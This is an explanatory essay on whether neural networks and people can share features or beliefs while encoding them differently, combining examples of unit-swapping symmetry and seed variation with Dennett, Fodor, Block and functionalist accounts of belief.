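# Can different neural networks share the same beliefs or features when each encodes them in its own way?

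## What would it mean for two networks to share a belief or a feature?

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output by passing numbers through many simple connected units. A training procedure, rather than a programmer, sets the strengths of the connections. Two training runs can produce networks that give the same answers with quite different connection strengths. Similarly, two people can both believe that whales are mammals, one from a schoolbook and the other from a documentary, and we don't assume that their brains are wired the same way. Philosophers of mind have long disagreed about what such co-believers (people or systems that believe the same proposition) must have in common internally. Machine-learning researchers now run experiments on the related question of whether the features of one trained network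 also appear in another.

Interpretability researchers try to work out what the numbers inside a trained network stand for, usually one model at a time. Whether they can reuse an interpretation on another model depends on how much the two models share internally.

### Units, weights and training

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism* describes the basic design of a neural network. Input units hold numbers that stand for something outside the network, such as the brightness of each pixel in a picture. Every connection from one unit to another has a weight, which may be positive or negative. A receiving unit multiplies each incoming number by the weight of its connection, adds the products, and applies a simple fixed function to the sum to get its activation. One common function, ReLU, leaves positive sums unchanged and turns negative sums into zero.

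Units are arranged in rows called layers, and the layers between input and output are called hidden layers. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, writes a layer as σ(Wx + b), where x is the list of incoming numbers, W is the table of weights, b is a list of constants (one for each unit) and σ is the fixed function. A layer's activations also form a list of numbers, or vector. With two units, the vector is a point on a plane, and with a thousand units it is a point in a thousand-dimensional space. Researchers call this space activation space.

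Training starts from random weights. The procedure repeatedly feeds in an example, compares the network's output with the desired one, and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would have brought the output closer. For a language model, the desired output is the next word or word fragment of a text. A number called the seed fixes the random choices in a run, which include the starting weights and usually the order of the examples. Two runs with the same program and data but different seeds therefore start from different weights and usually go through the examples in a different order.

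### Why a feature is usually a direction

A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, such as a curve in an image or a plural subject in a sentence. Some features have a unit to themselves. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of units that respond to curves in the early layers of InceptionV1, an image classifier. But many other units respond to several unrelated things, and units that respond to only one feature seem to be rare in large language models. A feature can also be spread across many units. In NETtalk, a 1987 network that learned to pronounce written English, vowels and consonants each had a characteristic pattern of activity across all the hidden units, rather than a unit of their own.

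Researchers therefore usually identify a feature with a direction in activation space, meaning a fixed proportion among the activations of many units. The further the activation vector extends along that direction, the more strongly the feature is present. In the special case where a feature has its own unit, the direction runs along that unit's axis. Elhage and colleagues argue that we should expect directions because each unit in the next layer computes a weighted sum, which can pick out a direction in a single step.

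Using directions also lets a network represent more features than it has units. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, a 2026 paper, notes that such a network cannot give each feature its own unit, but can give each one its own direction if the directions are allowed to overlap a little. Levine's illustration puts five features on a plane, 72 degrees apart like the points of a pentagon. If two neighbouring features are fully active at once, the reading for each is 1.31 instead of the true value of 1. The error does little harm as long as few features are active together.

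This linear representation hypothesis remains a hypothesis, and *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) still presents it as something investigators assume when they study a network whose features are unknown. Some interpretable features have a more complicated geometry than a single line. The word "feature" also has no settled definition. Elhage and colleagues consider three definitions and lean towards calling a feature a property that a sufficiently large network will reliably devote a unit to, though they admit this is slightly circular. The definition is also awkward for asking whether networks share features, because it makes features common to large networks partly by definition. Defining a feature more loosely, as a property that a given network represents, leaves that question open.

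### Swapping two units

Take a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each either −1 or +1. Its job is to tell whether they differ: a positive output means "different", a negative one "same". It has two hidden units:

- A = ReLU(x₂ − x₁)
- B = ReLU(x₂ − x₁ + 2)
- output = 2A − B + 1

These weights are a whole-number version of a trained solution from *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (Theiss, Saxe and colleagues, 2026). If the hidden units swap places, each keeping its incoming weights, its constant and its outgoing weight, the first position holds B and the second holds A. The output is then −1 times the first activation plus 2 times the second, plus 1.

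| Inputs (x₁, x₂) | Hidden activations before | Output before | Hidden activations after | Output after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (−1, −1) | (0, 2) | −1 | (2, 0) | −1 |
| (+1, −1) | (0, 0) | +1 | (0, 0) | +1 |
| (−1, +1) | (2, 4) | +1 | (4, 2) | +1 |
| (+1, +1) | (0, 2) | −1 | (2, 0) | −1 |

The outputs agree on these four inputs and on any others, because the network adds the same terms in a different order. If P is the matrix that reorders the hidden units, then W₂P⁻¹σ(PW₁x) = W₂σ(W₁x), since σ acts on each unit separately. Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025), in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, credit the general result to Hecht-Nielsen in 1990.

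Yet the description "The first hidden unit is active only when x₂ exceeds x₁" was true before the swap and is false after it. The activations also have no meaning apart from the weights applied to them. If the hidden units are swapped but the outgoing weights stay where they were, the four outputs become 5, 1, 7 and 5, so the network's answer is "different" every time.

The units in a layer of n can be ordered in n! ways, or 3,628,800 for ten units, without changing the network's output. In a ReLU network, one can also double a unit's incoming weights and constant and halve its outgoing weights with no effect on the output. Elhage and colleagues point out that when no fixed function acts on the units one by one, as with the vectors that language models use for words, one can apply any invertible transformation and undo it in the next set of weights. This can change every coordinate without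 changing what the model computes. An encoding, meaning the particular weights and activations by which a network carries a piece of information, is therefore idiosyncratic in the sense that many different encodings produce the same output.

### Different seeds, different solutions

Networks that differ only by swaps and rescalings have the same solution. Training from different starting points can also produce solutions that swaps and rescalings can't turn into one another. Theiss and colleagues trained 1,000 two-unit networks on the same-or-different task. Every run used all four examples at every step, so only the random starting weights varied. The error fell almost to zero in 296 runs, and the researchers found six types among those networks after discounting swaps and rescalings.

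The network above belongs to a type with 32 members. A more common type, with 83, computes ReLU(x₂ − x₁) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂) − 1, which is the size of the difference between the inputs, minus 1. The most common type, with 88, computes 1 minus the size of their sum. Both formulas are again in whole numbers. All three types classify the four training examples correctly. On the input (0, 0), which was not in the training set, the difference-based formula gives −1, "same", and the sum-based formula gives +1, "different".

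Language models show the effect on a larger scale. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) compared ten training runs at each of five model sizes, where runs of the same size differed only in their random seed. Models of the same size reached similar accuracy, except for two runs of the largest size whose training became unstable. But models of the same size agreed only moderately in their answers to individual multiple-choice science questions, at about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

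Those models are small, with at most 410 million weights, and size seems to matter. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the probabilities that differently seeded models assign to the next word-fragment. The models' predictions converged sharply early in training and then diverged. The larger models slowly converged again, faster as size increased, but the smaller ones never did. The seed still has an effect at moderate scale. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports large differences in test accuracy between models of 1.3 billion weights, even when they were trained on the data in the same order and differed only in their starting weights.

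*Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) tracked how much different kinds of text contribute at each stage of training. It tentatively found that the order of the data matters somewhat more than the starting weights. The broad pattern stayed the same across ordinary changes of seed, so randomness does not change everything about a run.

### Outputs, organisation, encoding

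Two systems can match at three levels, and a good deal of the disagreement about sharing comes from mixing them up.

In the loosest sense, two systems match if they give the same answers to the same inputs. We have to specify which inputs, as the example of (0, 0) shows.

Two networks match more closely when they have the same functional organisation, which is the pattern of causes and effects among a system's inner states, regardless of what those states are made of. The original network and its swapped version share this organisation. In both, one unit pushes the output up when x₂ exceeds x₁ and another pushes it down, and their positions don't matter.

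Two networks match most closely when they match in encoding, meaning that their weights and activations are the same. An exact copy, unlike the swapped network, matches the original in this way. For networks of the same design, a match in encoding guarantees a match in organisation, which in turn guarantees the same outputs.

The reverse does not hold, because two networks can give the same outputs and still be organised differently. One of the small networks computes 2A − B + 1, and another computes ReLU(x₂ − x₁) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂) − 1. Algebra shows that they give exactly the same number for any inputs between −1 and +1, including fractions. But if B is set to zero, the first network answers "different" to everything, whereas the second still gets three of the four training examples right if either of its units is set to zero. No relabelling of units can turn one of these patterns of damage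 into the other, so the two networks are organised differently.

At a coarser level of description, however, the two networks have the same organisation, because both measure how far apart their inputs are and compare the result with a threshold. A claim that two networks have the same organisation therefore needs to specify a level of detail, just as a claim that they have the same outputs needs to specify a set of inputs. Real networks rarely match completely at any level, so researchers use numerical scores of similarity. Which level matters for belief is a philosophical question. On Daniel Dennett's view, for example, whether a system has a belief depends mostly on the patterns in what it does.

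### Features and beliefs

A belief is a state of taking a proposition to be true, and it helps explain what the believer says and does. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, John goes to the kitchen because he wants a beer and believes there is one in the refrigerator. A feature can represent a topic without representing any claim about it as true. For example, a network may have a direction that is active whenever dogs come up, presumably including for "dogs have fur", "dogs have no fur" and the question whether dogs have fur. Its activity therefore doesn't indicate whether dogs have fur. To believe that they do, a network would need a state that relates dogs to fur and represents that relation as fact.

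When a network processes a photograph, an active dog feature may already amount to a belief that there is a dog in the picture. Such a belief would concern the current input and disappear with it, and it would not change the standing belief about fur.

Two systems can therefore share features but differ in belief. Levine describes a delivery drone whose map mislabels a highway as the place to set down a pizza. A second drone could have the same features for highways and destinations but a correct map. An investigator who compared only the features would find a perfect match, even though the drones have different beliefs about where to land.

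The usual evidence for features has another weakness as evidence for beliefs. To look for a feature, researchers often train a probe, a simple classifier that reads a property off a network's activations. Levine warns that a successful probe may have found only a correlate of the property, one the network never uses. To show that the network uses what the probe found, researchers have to intervene, by overwriting that part of the activation with its value from another input and checking whether the behaviour changes. A belief has to help explain behaviour, so a probe's success alone cannot establish one. Even a successful intervention on the dog direction would show only that the network uses information about dogs, not that it has a belief about their fur.

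Evidence about beliefs does not settle whether networks share features either. Levine describes a theorem by Richens and Everitt about agents that keep choosing well while an experimenter changes their environment. Suppose an agent must pick one of two treatments, and a hidden condition determines which one works. The experimenter varies how likely the condition is and notes the probability at which the agent switches treatments. If the experimenter knows the agent's goal, this switching point reveals the agent's implicit estimate of how well each treatment works, and enough such tests recover a whole model of causes and effects. Two agents that switch at the same points would share that model, as far as behaviour can show. The theorem does not establish how, or whether, either agent represents the model internally.

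## Can people share a belief without sharing an inner state?

The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that people can share a belief without sharing an inner state. In *Three Kinds of Intentional Psychology* (1981), he gives the example of a murder. Jacques shoots his uncle dead in Trafalgar Square, and Sherlock arrests him on the spot. Tom reads about it in the *Guardian*, and Boris in *Pravda*, the Soviet newspaper. The four men have had very different experiences, but they all believe that a Frenchman has committed murder in Trafalgar Square.

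Dennett thinks this shared belief requires very little. The four men did not all say the sentence, even silently, and we can suppose that the thought never occurred to any of them in that form. If it had, it would have meant something quite different to Jacques than to Tom. They share a property that we notice only when we describe people in terms of beliefs and desires, the everyday practice that philosophers call folk psychology. Dennett accepts that practice but rejects the further assumption that each of the four heads must contain a similarly structured object, which he calls "misplaced concreteness".

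### Predicting what a believer will do

Dennett's account of what the four do share starts from the way people predict one another. Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, distinguishes three methods of prediction, or "stances", and illustrates them with a computer that plays chess. From the physical stance, one works out the machine's next move from its electrical state and the laws of physics. This would work in principle, but it would take far too long. From the design stance, one follows the instructions in the program and assumes that every part does its job. An opponent who can do neither can still ask which move would be most reasonable, given the aims of chess and the position on the board, and expect the machine to make it. This third method is the intentional stance. ("Intentional" is the philosophers' term for states that are about something, and it doesn't imply doing things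 on purpose.)

In the third method, which Dennett (1981) sets out in *True Believers*, we treat the system as a rational agent. We work out which beliefs it ought to have, given its place in the world and its purpose, and which desires it ought to have. We then predict that it will act to satisfy those desires in light of those beliefs. As a working rule, we credit the system with all the truths that matter to its interests and that its experience has made available. False beliefs need a special explanation, which will mostly consist of true beliefs. For example, a man who mistakenly believes that there is a snake on the barstool also has the true beliefs that he is in a bar and that he seems to see a snake.

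The rule assigns the same belief to all four men in the Trafalgar Square story, since each has had access to the fact and has some reason to take an interest in it. They may still behave differently. If a judge asks what happened, we expect Sherlock to describe the murder, whereas Jacques, who wants to stay out of prison, may well deny it. Both predictions rely on the same belief, combined with different desires. People therefore share a belief in Dennett's sense if it appears in the best predictive account of each, even if they don't give the same answers to the same questions, which was the loosest kind of match between two networks.

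In 1971 Dennett claimed only that we can predict some systems by ascribing beliefs to them, and that the predictions are the same whether or not we call what we ascribe "beliefs". He later made the bolder claim that any system is a believer in the fullest sense if this strategy predicts its behaviour reliably and in great quantity. The requirement of quantity matters because he admits that the strategy works to some extent even for thermostats, apple trees and lightning. It adds nothing for a lectern, because we already know that a lectern will stay where it is without supposing that it wants to.

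The philosopher Stephen Stich thought much of this theory was close to the truth, but he objected to its reliance on rationality. In *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (2011, reprinting an essay from the early 1980s), he points out that an ideally rational agent would believe everything that follows from its beliefs. He imagines an engineer, Oscar, who has to stop any factory operation that might cause an explosion. Oscar's data entail an equation that any competent safety engineer would recognise as a sign of trouble, but nobody can know that the data entail it until a Cambridge professor proves a new theorem, six months after the factory explodes. By the ideal standard, Oscar believed the equation all along, so he and the professor share a belief. We would ordinarily say that he did not believe it, and his defence before the board of inquiry depends on that.

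Dennett replies that we start by assuming perfect rationality and revise downward as circumstances require. But to do this, we need to know which inferences a particular person will draw. When a boy at a lemonade stand gives the wrong change, Stich says, we first think that he isn't very good at sums yet, not that he has strange beliefs about coins. We are judging how the boy reasons, but we can do so by watching him make mistakes, without looking inside his head. Stich's objection is therefore a serious problem for the ideal of perfect rationality, but less of one for the claim that people can share a belief without sharing a mechanism.

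### Two definitions of a shared belief

What do two people have in common when they both believe that snow is white? One possible answer treats a belief as a state of a computing machine. A Turing machine is an idealised computer governed by a table, which lists the states the machine can be in and specifies what it does next in each state for each input. The definition would then be:

- x believes that snow is white if and only if x runs program M and is in state S of that program.

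Dennett proposes a different definition, which in slightly simplified form is:

- x believes that snow is white if and only if we can predict x by attributing to x the belief that snow is white.

The second definition looks circular because belief appears on both sides. Dennett answers that it becomes informative once we have a systematic way of attributing beliefs, which the intentional stance is supposed to provide. He argues that we already accept the same kind of answer for Turing machines. We count a machine built from gears and one built from transistors as being in the same state if a single table, applied to both, predicts what both will do. We don't also require them to share a physical ingredient.

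Dennett rejects the first definition mainly because people probably don't run the same program. In a passage Stich quotes, Dennett says that, given how much people differ in nature and upbringing, a common program is no more likely than physically identical brains. If believing that snow is white required one particular program, discovering that people have different programs might show that they have no beliefs at all.

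Dennett imagines psychologists discovering that the inner workings of left-handed people are radically different from everyone else's. He pictures newspaper headlines announcing that scientists have proved left-handers incapable of belief, or that diabetics have no desires. He thinks we would reject such conclusions however the science turned out, partly because we are attached to our old vocabulary, but also because we already know that left-handers fit the patterns we describe in terms of belief and desire. For instance, a left-hander who wants milk and has just seen someone put it in the fridge will look in the fridge.

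The headlines are a strong argument against defining a belief by a detailed program, but a weaker one against defining it by some coarser organisation. Left-handers and right-handers might differ in every detail of their processing, yet still both have some states that carry information and others that set goals, connected in the same general way. Functionalists, who define mental states by their causes and effects, could accept Dennett's whole story and say that people with the same belief share this coarser organisation.

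Dennett requires even less. In another passage that Stich discusses, he imagines Mary and two robots. The first robot, Ruth, has inner processes that model Mary's as closely as you like, though her physical parts may be quite different. She shares Mary's functional organisation but not her encoding. The second, Sally, has a program that produces the same outputs as Ruth's from the same inputs, but by a very different method. Sally may take longer over some answers or make different slips, but she performs the same actions as Mary when we describe those actions in ordinary terms. For Dennett, attributing all of Mary's beliefs to Sally predicts Sally's actions just as well as attributing them to Ruth predicts Ruth's. Ned Block's imaginary machine, which looks up every reply in a vast table, tests whether this standard is too lenient.

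### How a shared pattern can be real

If we can see what co-believers share only by interpreting them, the shared belief might exist only in the interpretation. Dennett's early writings encouraged this worry by describing beliefs as "idealized fictions" used for predicting actions. In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) defends a position he calls mild realism and compares beliefs to centres of gravity. A centre of gravity is a mathematical point, not a special particle we could find by cutting the object open, but it has a definite location and helps explain why a tall vase falls over more easily than a squat one. An abstract object must be more than well defined to be worth taking seriously, however. Dennett's "lost sock centre", the centre of the smallest sphere that could be drawn around all the socks he has ever lost, also has a precise location but is useless.

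Dennett then gives a test for whether a pattern is real, using six pictures, or frames, each made of ten rows of ninety dots. The same program printed all six. In each row it printed ten black dots, then ten white dots, and so on, so that the rows line up to form five black bars. It also added random errors, more in some frames than in others.

We can describe a frame completely by giving the colour of each dot, which takes 900 bits, where one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. If there are only a few errors, stating the rule for the bars and then listing the exceptions is shorter. Ten bits are enough to number any of the 900 dots, so nine exceptions would take 90 bits, plus a small number for the rule. Dennett says a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the dot-by-dot description, whether or not anyone can produce the shorter one.

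A simple numbered list of exceptions stops saving space at 90 errors, or 10 per cent of the dots. The pattern is still there, though, and a more efficient code can exploit it. At 25 per cent errors, the standard formula from information theory gives a minimum of about 730 bits on average, which is still less than 900. At 50 per cent, the minimum is 900 bits and the rule no longer helps. Dennett's sixth frame has this error rate and looks like random dots, even though the same program produced it.

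Two of the other frames show the same pattern of five bars with 25 per cent noise, but the wrong dots are in different places. Dennett thinks people can share a belief in a similar way. Tom and Boris differ in many details of what they say and do, but one short description, that they believe a Frenchman committed the murder, helps to predict the behaviour of both.

Someone who knew all the details could still miss a pattern of this kind. Dennett imagines Martians who can predict a stockbroker's every finger movement and vocal vibration as he orders 500 shares in General Motors. If they don't see that he could have placed the same order, with the same effect on the market, through many other movements and sounds, they have missed something real. Their physics is correct, but they can't learn from it what the broker has in common with someone who places the same order by letter.

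This kind of realism allows for cases without a definite answer. Two interpreters might attribute different beliefs to the same person, each treating as noise some of the behaviour that the other predicts. If both predict about equally well overall, Dennett says no deeper fact determines which beliefs the person really has. There may then also be no fact about whether that person shares a particular belief with someone else.

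### A chess program that likes to move its queen

Jerry Fodor, Dennett's main opponent on this question, thought the pattern must ultimately be a pattern of structures in the brain. On his theory, the brain uses an inner code called the language of thought. To believe that snow is white is to have a sentence in this code that means "snow is white" and plays the right part in one's mental processes. On the simplest version, Jacques, Sherlock, Tom and Boris would each have an inner sentence about a Frenchman and a murder.

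Dennett (1975), in *Brain Writing and Mind Reading*, imagines a surgeon who writes such a sentence, "I have an older brother living in Cleveland", directly into the brain of a man with no siblings. When a friend asks whether he has any brothers or sisters, the man says that he has an older brother in Cleveland. The friend then asks for the brother's name. The man might realise that he has no brother and wonder why he said so, or he might insist that he is an only child and also has an older brother. Dennett thinks the surgeon has not given him the belief in either case, because a real belief that one has a brother is connected with many others, including beliefs about the brother's name and about one's parents.

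If Dennett is right, two people could have the same inner sentence while only one of them has the belief. But the case doesn't refute Fodor, because his theory requires the sentence to play the right part in the person's thinking, and the surgeon's sentence plainly doesn't. It does suggest that investigators who found a matching item in two heads would also have to check what it does in each.

Dennett's better-known counterexample is in "A Cure for the Common Code?", his review of Fodor's *The Language of Thought*. A designer of chess programs complained that a rival program "thinks it should get its queen out early". The remark was useful because opponents could use it to predict that they would be able to chase the queen around the board. The program contained many explicit representations, but none meant anything like "I should get my queen out early". Its tendency to bring the queen out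 early resulted from its other operations.

Suppose a chess program gives a position a higher score when its pieces can move to more squares. A queen in the middle of an empty board can move to 27 squares, more than any other piece, so the program may prefer moves that bring its queen into the open, even without a rule about moving the queen early. A second program does have such a rule. An opponent who attributes to both programs the belief that the queen should come out early will make the same useful prediction about each, although only the second has a line of code that corresponds to that belief.

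Fodor replied in *Psychosemantics* (1987), a defence of folk psychology, by distinguishing core cases of belief from derivative ones. In a core case, having the thought is an event that causes other thoughts or actions, as when a player thinks "I'd better get my queen out" and therefore moves it. Fodor holds that such a player must have an inner representation with that content. The chess program never has that thought during its calculations, so its "belief" is derivative, and Fodor's theory doesn't require a representation of it.

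This is a good defence of the theory, but it concedes a lot to Dennett, because people have an enormous number of beliefs that they have never considered. Dennett later added to the Trafalgar Square story that Boris also believes that salmon don't wear hearing aids. Boris may have copied the sentence about the Frenchman from *Pravda* and translated it into an inner code, but he is much less likely to have acquired his belief about salmon that way, since presumably nobody ever told him that they don't wear hearing aids. If such beliefs are derivative, two people can share them without having matching inner sentences, as Dennett said. Even the belief about the Frenchman may be derivative, since Dennett asks us to suppose that it never occurred to any of the four. The remaining dispute is whether people who share a belief must have a matching state when they think of it and act on it.

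The two chess programs also raise a problem for Dennett. If the rules changed so that a queen could move only one square at a time, the first program would have less reason to bring its queen out, but the second would still follow its rule. An interpreter who had seen only ordinary games would attribute the same belief to both programs, while one who had also seen the altered games would distinguish a preference for mobile pieces from a fixed policy about queens. Dennett can accept this, because attributing different beliefs to the programs now gives better predictions. But the more situations an interpretation has to cover, the more differences in inner organisation are likely to affect which beliefs the interpreter attributes.

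### Different routes to the same belief

The Trafalgar Square example is persuasive partly because the four men learned about the murder in such different ways. But Jacques and Boris might acquire the belief through different experiences and still end up with the same kind of inner state, just as one pupil can work out 7 + 5 and another 3 × 4 and both get 12.

Among the small same-or-different networks, some pairs with different starting weights reached the same solution and others did not. We therefore cannot tell whether two networks ended up with the same organisation just from knowing that they started differently. Likewise, we cannot tell from the four men's biographies whether their brains now share something that corresponds to the belief.

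Dennett's argument therefore needs more than the difference in routes. He can add that the four probably don't store the same information. Jacques remembers shooting his uncle and knows that he is French, while Boris remembers a news report. If someone asks whether a Frenchman has killed anyone in Trafalgar Square, each can work out the answer from what he remembers. So they may have had no matching state before the question, even if they have one while answering it. People might plausibly share a belief in this way without a matching stored item, but the story cannot show that their brains work like this.

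He can also point out that we are confident all four men have the belief without knowing anything about their brains. The murder story and the headlines both support this well. But the fact that we can recognise something without knowing its inner structure doesn't show that it has no common inner structure. People could recognise water long before they knew that it was H₂O. Fodor could say that beliefs are like water in this respect, and that our predictions succeed because people have inner states that correspond to the beliefs we attribute to them.

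Dennett allows that people might turn out to have such states. In *True Believers* he treats the language of thought as a serious hypothesis about how the brain produces such predictable behaviour. He denies only that having a language of thought is what makes someone a believer. Finding the same state in all four men would help explain why the same attribution works for each of them, but Dennett would say they share the belief even if neuroscientists found four different states.

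According to Stich, Dennett wanted this independence from brain science because he thought people could be morally responsible only if they really have beliefs and desires, and he did not want a discovery about the brain to show that nobody does. But it also means that no discovery about the men's brains could, by itself, show that Dennett is wrong about what they share. Someone who thinks beliefs are particular states inside us that cause what we do therefore has a reason to doubt that Dennett's definition is about beliefs at all.

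## Why do some philosophers say co-believers must share an inner organisation?

A prospector says that he went west because he wanted to get rich and believed there was gold in the hills. Suppose he also believed that mountain air would cure his cough. He had two good reasons to go, but he may have acted on only one. *A Defense of Intentional Realism* (Klempner, 1997) uses a similar gold-rush explanation to present an argument by the philosopher Donald Davidson. Davidson held that the only way to single out the reason the man acted on is to say that it caused him to go and the other didn't.

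If beliefs cause actions, every believer must have something inside that causes those actions. Fodor said it would be "the end of the world" if his wanting something were not literally responsible for his reaching for it. Dennett can tell the prospector's two reasons apart without looking inside him, since a man who went for the gold would turn back on hearing that it had run out. But someone who shares Fodor's outlook will want an inner cause to explain that difference in behaviour too.

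Even so, it follows only that each of two co-believers has some inner cause, and the two causes might be of quite different kinds. To conclude that co-believers share an organisation, we need a theory on which a state is a belief because it has the right pattern of causes and effects. Functionalism is the best-known such theory.

### States defined by what they do

Behaviourists identified mental states with dispositions to behave. Wanting an ice cream cone, for example, might be a disposition to take one when somebody offers it. But Block points out in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* that a person who wants the cone will take it only if she realises that it is ice cream, so a definition of the desire has to mention her beliefs. Functionalists accept this, and define each mental state by its causal relations to inputs, outputs and other mental states.

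Block, in *Troubles with Functionalism*, illustrates the idea with a machine that sells Coke for ten cents:

| Coin | In State 1 | In State 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Nickel (5 cents) | Gives nothing, goes to State 2 | Gives a Coke, goes to State 1 |
| Dime (10 cents) | Gives a Coke, stays in State 1 | Gives a Coke and a nickel, goes to State 1 |

A machine in State 2 has, in effect, five cents of credit. One machine could record the credit with a lever and another with an electric charge, and both would be in State 2.

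Machine functionalism, which Block traces to the philosopher Hilary Putnam, applies this to people, with a much larger table. Its simplest version is the definition Dennett rejected, under which two people share a belief only if they run the same program and are in the same state of it. One problem is that people's programs differ. Another is that the Coke machine is in exactly one state at a time. If believing that whales are mammals were a state of that kind, everyone who believed it would have all the same mental states, so two people could not agree about whales while disagreeing about politics.

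The lever and the electric charge are an example of multiple realisation, in which physically different systems are in the same functional state. Functionalists used multiple realisation to argue against the identity theory, the view that each type of mental state is a type of brain state. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the identity theory implies that creatures with brains unlike ours could not share our beliefs, however similar their behaviour and internal organisation were to ours.

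Block warns that a difference in materials doesn't prove the functionalists' point. Wood and metal can have the same temperature because their molecules can have the same average kinetic energy, which is a physical property. Functionalists argue that nobody can think of a comparable physical property that all and only machines in State 2 would have.

David Lewis's version of functionalism takes its pattern of causes from common sense instead of a machine table. Imagine writing down everything people ordinarily assume about mental states as one long theory. Block's miniature example contains only three assumptions: skin damage causes pain, pain causes worry and a cry of "ouch", and worry causes a wrinkled brow. Lewis adapts a method devised by Frank Ramsey, which replaces each mental word with a variable and keeps the words for inputs and outputs. This gives a definition of pain that mentions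 neither pain nor worry:

- x is in pain if and only if there are two states, F₁ and F₂, such that skin damage causes F₁, F₁ causes "ouch" and F₂, F₂ causes a wrinkled brow, and x is in F₁.

A definition of believing that there is beer in the refrigerator would have the same form but rely on a much longer common-sense theory. The theory would include the assumption that someone who has this belief and wants a beer will usually go to the refrigerator. Two co-believers must each have a state that plays the role this theory describes, but their brains can differ in every other way. Dennett's left-handers would presumably qualify as co-believers. Lewis still requires more than Dennett does, because the states must really exist and cause one another.

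Block uses "psychofunctionalism" for the view that the pattern should come from scientific psychology. The theory could then include discoveries about memory or reasoning that go beyond common sense, and its inputs and outputs could be signals in nerve cells. Co-believers would have to match in every respect covered by the science. The headlines Dennett made fun of might then be true. If the correct theory described how right-handers process information and left-handers did it differently, left-handers would not have beliefs as the theory defines them.

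Block argues that functionalists can't find a level of detail that works. If they require too little, they attribute minds to things that have none, a fault he calls liberalism. He imagines a body like yours with a crowd of little men in its head. A card on the wall shows the current state in your machine table. One man's only job is to press a button and change the card to M when the card shows G and a particular light comes on. Together the men carry out the whole table, so the body behaves as you would, but it seems doubtful that the system has a mind.

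If functionalists require too much shared organisation, they exclude creatures that plainly have minds, which is chauvinism. Block imagines Martians who write for our journals and make films we enjoy, but psychologists discover that their minds differ from ours as if the two were built on different engineering decisions. For instance, one kind of mind might reason directly in the sentences of an everyday language, while the other first translates them into a logical code that makes inference simpler. Block thinks it would be crude chauvinism to deny that the Martians are intelligent. A human and a Martian could presumably both believe that a film starts at seven. Any organisation that co-believers must share would then have to be coarse enough to cover both ways of reasoning.

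### A machine that looks up its answers

Block argues in the same paper that behaviour isn't enough for intelligence, although the Martian example might suggest that only behaviour matters. He begins with the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which. Judges are easy to fool. Joseph Weizenbaum wrote a program of about two hundred lines that imitated a psychiatrist, mostly by picking out words such as "father" and responding with stock questions. His secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it privately. Block therefore considers a stricter standard, on which a system is intelligent if it would respond sensibly to anything anyone might type.

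He then describes a machine that would meet this standard without any intelligence. Its programmers list every sensible conversation that fits into a fixed time, such as an hour. When someone types a remark, the machine finds a conversation on the list that begins with that remark and prints the next line. When the person types again, it finds a conversation that begins with the three lines so far and prints the fourth. If someone asks whether whales are mammals, it can answer "yes", just as a believer would, but the programmers did all the thinking when they wrote the list.

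Dennett replies that nobody could build such a machine, because the number of possible conversations grows too fast. A vocabulary of 1,000 words gives 10³⁰ strings of ten words. Even if only one string in a trillion makes sense, that leaves 10¹⁸ possible remarks. A list of every sequence of five remarks would then need 10⁹⁰ entries, far more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe. Any real system that keeps responding sensibly must therefore work out its answers without storing them all, so its behaviour is good evidence about what is going on inside it.

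This is a good reply if we want to know how to recognise a believer, but it is less effective against a claim about what intelligence is, because then the machine only has to be conceivable. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a later response to Block, challenges that claim too, arguing that the machine lacks intelligence because of its linguistic behaviour, so the example doesn't show that inner processes matter.

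Even if Block is right about the lookup table, he has ruled out only one way of producing the behaviour. Genuine believers might still produce it in different ways, as his own Martian example suggests.

### Sentences in the head

Fodor's more specific proposal, the language of thought, is that co-believers have the same computational relation to inner sentences with the same meaning. Philosophers often picture this relation as having the sentence in a "belief box". If one person believes that whales are mammals and another merely wishes they were, they have the same sentence in different boxes. Two co-believers' sentences can differ physically, just as a printed sentence can differ from a handwritten copy.

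The theory makes it fairly easy to see how a belief could cause an action, because some part of the brain embodies the sentence and can affect other parts. Klempner says that with a suitable scanner and enough knowledge of psychology, we could point to that part and truthfully call it the person's belief.

Fodor also argues from systematicity, which means that anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. A tourist who has memorised whole sentences from a phrase book might say one but not the other, because she doesn't know how the words combine. Fodor concludes that thoughts, like sentences, have parts that we can rearrange. He acknowledges that this conclusion depends on there being no other explanation, and Klempner argues that a view like Dennett's can accommodate systematicity without inner sentences.

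Fodor's theory also needs an account of what makes an inner sentence in one head mean the same as an inner sentence in another.

### How one disagreement spreads

One natural answer is that a belief gets its content from its connections with other beliefs, which the sentence written by Dennett's imaginary surgeon lacked. If every connection counts, the view is called holism, and it makes shared beliefs very hard to find. Suppose Ann and Ben have three beliefs each:

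| Ann | Ben |
|---|---|
| Whales are mammals. | Whales are mammals. |
| Whales eat krill. | Whales eat krill. |
| Krill are animals. | Krill are plants. |

Ann and Ben seem to share two beliefs, but Ann can infer from her second and third beliefs that whales eat animals, while Ben can infer from his that whales eat plants. "Whales eat krill" therefore connects to different beliefs for each of them. If a belief's connections determine its content, Ann and Ben believe different things when they say "Whales eat krill".

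The difference then spreads to "Whales are mammals". Ann and Ben can each combine this belief with "Whales eat krill" to infer that some mammals eat krill. But their beliefs about what whales eat already differ, so their beliefs that whales are mammals are connected to different beliefs and must differ too. They have no belief in common, even though they would both say the first two sentences.

No two people agree about everything, so on this view no two people would share any belief. If Ann learned something new, she would no longer have the beliefs she had before. A generalisation such as "people who believe it is raining take umbrellas" would apply to at most one person at a time.

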